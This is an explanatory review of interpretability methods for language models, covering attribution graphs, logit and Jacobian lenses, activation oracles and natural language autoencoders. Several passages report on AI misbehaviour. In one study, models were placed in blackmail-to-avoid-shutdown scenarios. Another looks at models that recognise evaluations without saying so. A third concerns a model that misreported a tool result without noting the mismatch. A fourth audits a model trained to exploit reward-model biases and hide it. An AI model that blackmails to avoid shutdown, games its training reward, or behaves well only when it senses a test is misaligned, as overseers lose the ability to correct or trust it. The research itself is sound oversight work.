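This is good evidence that the Texas step is real. Lindsey and colleagues point out that some of the effects on other features follow automatically from how they intervene, so the changed answers are stronger evidence than those effects.

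Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path works out the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Other paths estimate the rough size of the total, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for 9 should then give 92, as if the model had added 6 and 6, but it gave 91, so the account is incomplete.

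There is a neat reason why the model needs intermediate nodes here. Suppose a single feature adds one amount for the first number and another for the second, and is active when the total is positive. Let f be that total. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four amounts. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and any feature that does detect it depends on others that first combine the two numbers.

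Addition also showed that readings from examples can be unreliable. The researchers at first thought the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" represented sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed it. They found the mistake by plotting its activity over all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Most concepts can't be checked this way because there is no complete list of cases.

### How often it works

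Lindsey and colleagues judged that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in those, they say, their explanation covers only a small fraction of what the model does.

To test how well the graphs predict the original model's behavior, Ameisen and colleagues also switched off one feature at a time and compared the effect on later features with the influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is fairly good. In a different test, changes to the replacement model and the original had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew quickly after that.

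The average path through a graph is 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. But the model may actually perform some of the missing steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, and the cross-layer version left this out.

People outside Anthropic can't repeat the work on Haiku, because its weights are private. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) introduced an open library that builds these graphs for other models. Its developers have tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and users can view the graphs on Neuronpedia.

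### Using ordinary neurons, or training sparser networks

A transcoder takes a lot of compute to train and doesn't reproduce the original model's computation exactly, so tracing the original neurons would be better if they were clear enough. Ameisen and colleagues tried this as a baseline and found that transcoder features did substantially better on all their measures. However, they set weakly active neurons to zero to make the remaining ones easier to interpret, which may have made the neurons do worse.

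Arora and colleagues at Transluce reached a more favourable result in 2025. In a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. They also traced how the model answers questions like the one about Dallas and found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as going from a city to its state. Changing those neurons changed the answer. Their method has no reconstruction error because it doesn't use a second model, but each neuron still has to be interpreted.

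In 2026, Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's pathways into modes. These are similar to PURE's clusters, but also cover how later neurons use the neuron's output.

OpenAI has instead tried to train networks that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues forced most of a language model's weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so someone tracing it has few lower nodes to check. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

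One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. Two early neurons detect the opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. This circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the network.

However, these models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For now, they are more useful for studying how circuits work than for replacing the models people use.

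### Where the trace breaks down

Attention causes the most serious gap in attribution graphs. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that an attention head copied "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt" before. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases like these their graphs are "essentially useless".

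Error nodes have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had learned from more ordinary text, but someone monitoring a model is often most interested in unusual text.

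A graph also lists only active features, although an inactive one can be just as important. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these features are off. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method works well if someone already has a suitable comparison in mind.

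Contributions that cancel remain a problem even with a good pruning program. In the three-pixel example, the left pixel's net contribution is 0, but it accounts for 44% of the total influence score because the score ignores signs. Pruning by this score correctly keeps the pixel, since removing it changes the result, but the score doesn't show that the pixel both raises and lowers the node.

Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced person can usually understand a graph overall in one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. Each graph explains one token, so reading the graphs for a 500-token reply would take 500 to 1,000 hours.

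It is also hard to combine these explanations into a general one. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The transcoder had split saying "during" into several narrower features, so the circuit for one prompt may use different features from the circuit for the next.

The weights between features don't depend on the prompt, but many of the largest ones connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. Among the features active on two-digit addition, most of the connections made sense. A general reading seems possible in a domain this narrow, where someone can list all the inputs.

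## Translating higher-level activity into words

Tracing works backwards from a node to the activity that produced it. Researchers can also work forwards, from an activation to what the rest of the model can do with it. Language models suit this approach because their last step already turns activations into words.

### The logit lens

At the end of a transformer, a matrix called the unembedding, W, converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step early, to the residual stream h at some middle layer:

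logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before the unembedding. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the website Hugging Face, applies the lens to a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the top tokens include "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

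The logit lens does badly in earlier layers because a model doesn't keep information in the same place from layer to layer. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding treats the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "web". A middle layer stores "spider" as (0, 1), and a later layer adds three times the second number to the first. The final stream is (3, 1), so the model predicts "spider". But the logit lens applies the unembedding directly to the middle layer's (0, 1), which gives "web".

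### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for what the later layers do. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that shows how much each number in one list changes when a number in another list rises slightly. In the two-number example, the Jacobian from the middle layer to the end has the rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). Multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (3, 1), which the unembedding correctly turns into "spider".

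In a real model the later layers aren't linear, so the Jacobian is different for every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. Within each prompt, they also average over every position t and every position t′ at or after it:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

If the 3 in the example were 5 in one prompt and 1 in another, the average would still be 3. Averaging over many prompts mostly removes effects that occur in only one, so the words at the top of the list are the ones this activity generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later, even if it never writes them in this text.

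Each layer has its own J, and each row of WJ is a direction in that layer's residual stream. The method therefore gives researchers one labelled node for every token in the vocabulary, without any examples or top-activating texts.

On the same Gemma prompt, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word from layer 22 to layer 24, several layers earlier than with the logit lens. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The intermediate results 21 and 42 appear nowhere in the prompt or the answer, but 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then the answer, 49.

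An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a linear map for each layer, but trains the map to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to show the model's final answer rather than the intermediate steps. They found the logit lens more useful because it picks up much of what the Jacobian lens does, though less reliably in early layers.

### Swapping one word for another

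Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". To test whether the model uses "spider" to reach that answer, the researchers measured how strongly an activation pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered "6".

They repeated the swap on 50 prompts that each require one unspoken step. It produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

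The model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number, since swapping intermediate concepts, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping answers, such as "8" for "6". If swapping "spider" changed the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

A second test started from directions that the researchers found without the lens. For each unspoken concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split the resulting direction in two. One part was the best approximation they could build from 25 lens directions, which covered only about 10 to 15% of its variance, and the other was everything left over. They tried swapping each part on 90 prompts:

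| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part built from lens directions | 61% |
| Everything left over | 28% |
| Everything left over, with the lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

The lens picks out a small part of the activity, but that part has most of the effect on these answers. This is stronger evidence than a list of plausible words. It also suggests why a method that aims to explain as much variance as possible might miss what matters for a particular answer.

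The same kind of swap worked less well in a broader test. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer 76 times. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens.

A word can be near the top of the lens's list without affecting what the model is doing, which matters when using the lens for monitoring. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal activity. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but kept writing in Spanish when told to continue the passage. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in both cases.

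In the second, the model continued a text whose lines all broke at about the same width. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

### What the lens leaves out

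In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. The early layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain it in a form an averaged linear map can't recover. Gurnee and colleagues don't know which. Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to them.

The lens can also show only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary. A prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. The list also doesn't show how its words are related. If it contains "dog", "man" and "bite", the reader can't tell who bit whom. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) partly addresses the first problem by deriving a direction from the text of a longer phrase and comparing that direction with the activation. The method completes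 the candidate phrases using the source text and a clue to their first token.

According to a later paper, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the averaging favours directions whose effects on later activity are large and consistent across positions and contexts. Such a direction may account for almost any share of a layer's variance. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the signal comes from a small fraction of the pairs of positions. It proposes building the lens from those pairs alone, since the others act mainly as noise.

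The paper compares the concepts it finds to the "global workspace" of one theory of consciousness. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call this parallel a landmark but list many differences from human minds. The Intrinsic Perspective criticises the parallel in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, arguing that a theory built only on what a system can report would be trivial.

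The lens is useful whether or not that parallel holds. Neel Nanda, who contributed to the same collection, replicated some of the findings on an open model. He considers the lens a good source of hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. Anthropic has released code for the lens, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open models.

Nanda's caution applies to an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as the model read the scenario. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the share of replies that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model may have held back from blackmail because it registered that the scenario was a test. But removing the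 directions also makes the model less likely to write those words, and a reply may continue differently simply because it never mentions a test.

### Asking questions about an activation

A list of single words leaves much of the interpretation to the reader. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences.

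Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. For example, if a conversation starts with an instruction to reply in French, a researcher can record an activation before the reply begins, ask the oracle what language the reply will be in, and correct it if it's wrong. The standard training data combines such questions with yes-or-no classification tasks and a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle predicts the text before or after the recorded activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that results kept improving as they added more varied tasks.

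They tested their oracles on situations far from the training data. In one test, they had fine-tuned a model to play Taboo, where it had to help the user guess the word "tree" without using it. The oracle identified both the aim of the game and the secret word.

This is not conclusive, because if the conversation mentions bark, leaves and shade, an oracle could recover those words from the activation and solve the riddle itself, even if the activation didn't contain "tree". Researchers call this text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. The paper also finds faults in the standard training data and proposes training on better conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, and text written by the model under study.

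The question can also influence the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles with a fairly simple recipe and found that rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

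### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

The main method in that paper, which Anthropic published in May 2026, doesn't ask a question at all. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed request to describe an activation. The activation itself, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of one token's embedding in that request. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs.
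2. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs. It contains the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, followed by a learned linear map that turns its own last activation into an estimate of the original.

The map is necessary because the reconstructor's own activation reflects a prompt containing a description, not the text the model originally read, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.

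If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training tries to reduce the average squared error:

L = average of |h − R(z)|²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the average would give an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction would give 1.

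An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never processed a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut texts off at random points and prompt Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features of each text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

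The second stage uses reinforcement learning, because gradients cannot pass from the reconstructor to the verbalizer through the words of the description. For each activation in their open models, the researchers sample several descriptions and reward those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. If three descriptions give errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write something like the first. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable English. By the end of this stage, the FVE reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

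This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Training could in principle produce a private code between the two parts, and in early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. To check whether the finished versions relied on such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

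The method takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens.

### A rabbit, a Russian speaker and a wrong sum

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried the method on a known case of planning. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second line, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

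To test this reading, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that position. The second line then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

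Since the edit introduced the word "mouse", it may have made that word more likely everywhere. Another experiment avoided this problem by using instructions that indicated the model would get a reward for even numbers. The model usually gave an even number, although the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adding the resulting difference increased the share of odd numbers more than adding a random direction did. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the even answers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce them through Anthropic's public interface.

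The method was most useful when the researchers didn't know what to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and rarely mentioned others.

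This suggested that the training data might contain examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. The researchers looked for such examples and found them. This case is the most convincing because they could check the explanation against the data.

In the third case, the model was given a calculation whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged its calculation tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 and didn't mention the mismatch. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a learned feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the misreported result. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the mismatch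 as it wrote the number, not that it had planned to deceive.

### Tests that the model recognises but doesn't mention

If a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in normal use. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so developers who search its replies for remarks about tests can miss this. In one blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and never called the situation a test, yet a description of its internal activity included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

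To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each reply and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A second model judged whether each description referred to a test, and one positive was enough to flag the whole transcript. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the second model on 97% of them.

The researchers compared 16 evaluations, seven of safety and nine of ability, with transcripts of real use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its replies. The blackmail evaluation was the only one in which more than 5% of replies mentioned a test.

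That comparison alone can't show what the model registered, because evaluation questions are often easy to recognise as such. A verbalizer might mention tests only because it recognised the format of a well-known programming benchmark. The researchers therefore made two further comparisons.

In one, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This test has the same weakness as the first, because the rewriting also removes features a verbalizer could recognise.

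In the other, the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed the activations. They computed a direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a similar one that didn't, then added or subtracted it at every layer. In all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share. This is better evidence that the method responds to the activity and not just to the wording of the question. It doesn't show how accurately the method measures awareness that arises without this intervention.

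The percentages mean little on their own. With 50 descriptions per transcript, if one description in a thousand were a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged. Two out of 50 is also too few to establish the background rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14%. The method can also miss cases. In the blackmail evaluation, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number whose replies explicitly mentioned a test, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare one evaluation or condition with another.

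### Details that aren't in the text

Verbalizers produce made-up details, much as image decoders do. The descriptions of the rabbit couplet quoted lines that weren't in the prompt. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the text from each description and check them against the original text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, such as supposed quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text.

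The training objective may explain this pattern. The verbalizer's description only has to lead the reconstructor to roughly the right activation, and the name of a famous Korean chronicle may do that for any passage about Korean records. A specific but wrong detail can thus convey a correct theme compactly. This would also explain why more training doesn't remove such details.

Deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims in a particular description were false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also examines what a reconstruction score reveals about individual claims, and compares the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer to an independent one. This comparison is sensible because two networks that learn together may rely on conventions that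 no other reader understands.

Repetition is a more practical guide. When the researchers ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. They therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and give little weight to a detail that appears only once. But all these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Researchers most want to rely on claims about the model's own processing, and nobody has measured how often those are false.

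### Reading the activation or guessing from context

A verbalizer is a capable language model, so if an activation contains a few facts about a conversation, the verbalizer could infer the rest and describe what a model would probably be doing in that situation. The description might be right even though the verbalizer inferred it instead of reading it from the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this can happen and that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a given description. They suspect that the verbalizer has less opportunity to guess than the original model would if someone asked it about the conversation afterwards, because the verbalizer receives one activation instead of the whole text. Unlike an oracle, it gets no question that might suggest an answer. It also can't copy the full text, since the texts exceed its 500-token limit. However, some descriptions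 quote the text word for word, and a summary may be enough for a good guess.

An audit of a deliberately misaligned model shows how hard it is to tell whether a description comes from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. It then trained the model to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with a verbalizer could discover the underlying motive without seeing the training data, and some descriptions even named the invented study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the information in the documents. A request for an omelette recipe might have been enough to make it produce that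 information. The descriptions are still useful to an auditor, but they are weaker evidence that the information came from the activation.

A high reconstruction score doesn't prove that a description explains what an activation represents. Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method, found that descriptions could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites this as early evidence that a description can identify an activation without describing it, as a fingerprint identifies a person without describing them. The paper also argues that a monitor with access to activations can outperform one that reads only the transcript only when the activation contains something that the text doesn't.

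Several groups have since looked for cases of this kind. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested four models on activations made by arithmetic, as in the analogy "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the word that completed the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. No text had produced these activations, so the verbalizer can't have succeeded by recovering a source text, although it may have described the nearest ordinary text.

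*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the verbalizer on facts that a text implies but doesn't state. In one test, the texts are English essays by people with nine native languages between them, and the verbalizer's descriptions have to reveal each writer's native language. The researchers also ask the model directly, in 32 wordings, to find out whether direct questions would also get the answer.

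The secret-word game is a more direct test if the verbalizer has never learned the secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers for four ordinary models, unchanged, to versions of those models fine-tuned to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying it. The descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions. Unlike in Anthropic's audit, the verbalizers' weights contained nothing about the secret, so the word must have come from the activations.

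It may still have worked the word out from hints. If the model has just written about something bright in the night sky, an activation that contains only those words could be enough to guess "moon". A useful control is to run the same conversations through the original model, which gets the same hints but has no secret word, and count how often the descriptions mention "moon".

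## Testing whether a reading is right

A reading such as "this node responds to dogs" implies that the node should be active when there is a dog in the picture and inactive when there isn't. A careful researcher first tests both predictions on inputs that were not used to write the description. If the description passes, it must also beat a baseline in which there is nothing to find. The researcher changes the node's value last, because this tests the stronger claim that the network uses what the node responds to.

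### Testing the description in both directions

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show dogs and 20 of those show beagles. The node is active on the 20 beagles and nothing else. Recall is the share of active photographs that fit the description, and precision is the share of photographs fitting the description that activate the node. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

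| Description | Photographs that fit it | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" | 100 | 20/20 = 1 | 20/100 = 0.2 | 0.33 |
| "Beagles" | 20 | 20/20 = 1 | 20/20 = 1 | 1 |
| "Beagle puppies" | 5 | 5/20 = 0.25 | 5/5 = 1 | 0.4 |

"Dogs" has perfect recall because every photograph that activates the node shows a dog, but low precision because the node is inactive for 80 of the 100 dogs. "Beagle puppies" has low recall, as does any description that covers only one of a polysemantic node's meanings.

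These definitions treat the description as a predictor of the node's activity. Someone who treats the node as a dog detector would swap the two names, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses.

Checking a description against only the top-activating examples measures recall, so a description that is too broad always passes. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that the most common test with human raters measures only recall. Accuracy, the share of all photographs that the description gets right, is no better. It is about 92% for "dogs" and would be about 98% for "submarines", because the node is inactive on 980 photographs and none of them shows a submarine.

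### Which scores fall when the labels are wrong

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scoring methods by damaging the labels on purpose. They started with a concept that matched a neuron well. In the missing labels test, they randomly removed half of the concept's labels, so that half of the beagles, for example, were no longer labeled as beagles. In the extra labels test, they added the label to random other inputs until twice as many inputs had it. A useful score should fall in both tests. A method passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

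| Score | Real neurons whose score fell with missing labels | With extra labels | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Correlation, on top examples plus random ones | 88% | 60% | Fail |
| Correlation, on an ordinary random sample | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Pass |

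Only two other methods passed, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures occurred because many nodes are rarely active. If 20 photographs in 100,000 show beagles, labelling 20 others as beagles lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.98%, but it lowers precision from 100% to 50%.

The fourth row matters most for language models because OpenAI's 2023 simulation scores used this kind of sample. When half of the test texts strongly activate the node, the correlation behaves much like recall. Tests on texts that a language model writes to fit the description have the opposite bias, because they show whether those texts activate the node but not what else does.

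Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, but a score that fails one can still be useful. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with a known function, such as those in the output layer, and measured how well each score separated correct descriptions from wrong ones. Correlation on an ordinary sample did best, at 0.88 out of 1. Precision had failed the missing labels test but got 0.80, almost the same as F1's 0.81.

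### High scores for wrong descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues had already found this problem in OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fitted the description. They also collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the description.

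On average, about a third of the text that fit a neuron's description didn't activate the neuron (precision 0.64), and half of the text that activated it didn't fit the description (recall 0.50). One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can score well. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses five top examples and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the random examples have only about a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake. A test that deliberately includes "2001" would reveal it.

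Their standard was strict because they counted any activation above zero as active. If weak activations matter little, as some later experiments suggest, these figures make the descriptions look worse than they are in practice, although missing "Thursday" is an error by any standard.

Vague wording also makes descriptions harder to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes lasagne, so the researcher has to decide before testing the description.

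### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

A good score may also reflect something other than what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature the autoencoders learned. Given this description and some texts with marked tokens, it then judged which markings matched the feature's real activity.

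In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because even they treat a given word in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on "Tuesday", and a language model can describe it correctly, even though the feature doesn't reflect anything the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues also suspect that random layers preserve, or even strengthen, a sparse structure that language already has.

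They don't claim that features from trained models are meaningless. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented topics or contexts. Features in the random models mostly stayed specific to one or a few tokens. An average score hides this difference, so it is more useful to look for features that the trained network has and its random copy lacks.

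Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In the version closest to an ordinary autoencoder, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These autoencoders scored almost as well as ordinary ones for the quality of their feature descriptions (0.87 against 0.90). They matched ordinary ones on a test of editing facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan without changing its output that Parisians speak French.

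However, a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A direction that starts at a right angle to the one needed can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, so these autoencoders could still learn a good deal. With completely fixed random directions, the editing score was about 0.6, compared with just over 0.7 for an ordinary autoencoder. That is still surprisingly high, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

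Another test is to retrain the autoencoder from different random starting weights and check whether the same feature appears. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with large autoencoders on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing nothing else, and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. A feature that disappears on retraining may still describe the activations correctly, but it is a weak candidate for a unit that the network itself uses.

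### Changing the node's value

To test whether the network uses a node, researchers have three main ways to change its value during a run:

- **Ablation** removes the node's usual value, by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated input. If the output changes, the output depended on that value, but this doesn't show what the value stood for.
- **Activation patching** gives the node the value it has on a chosen second input. If the two inputs differ only in X and the output changes to match the second input, the network uses the node to carry information about X.
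- **Steering** pushes the node to a value the researcher chooses, sometimes far outside its normal range. A change in behaviour shows that the node can influence it, but the network may not normally produce that behaviour in this way.

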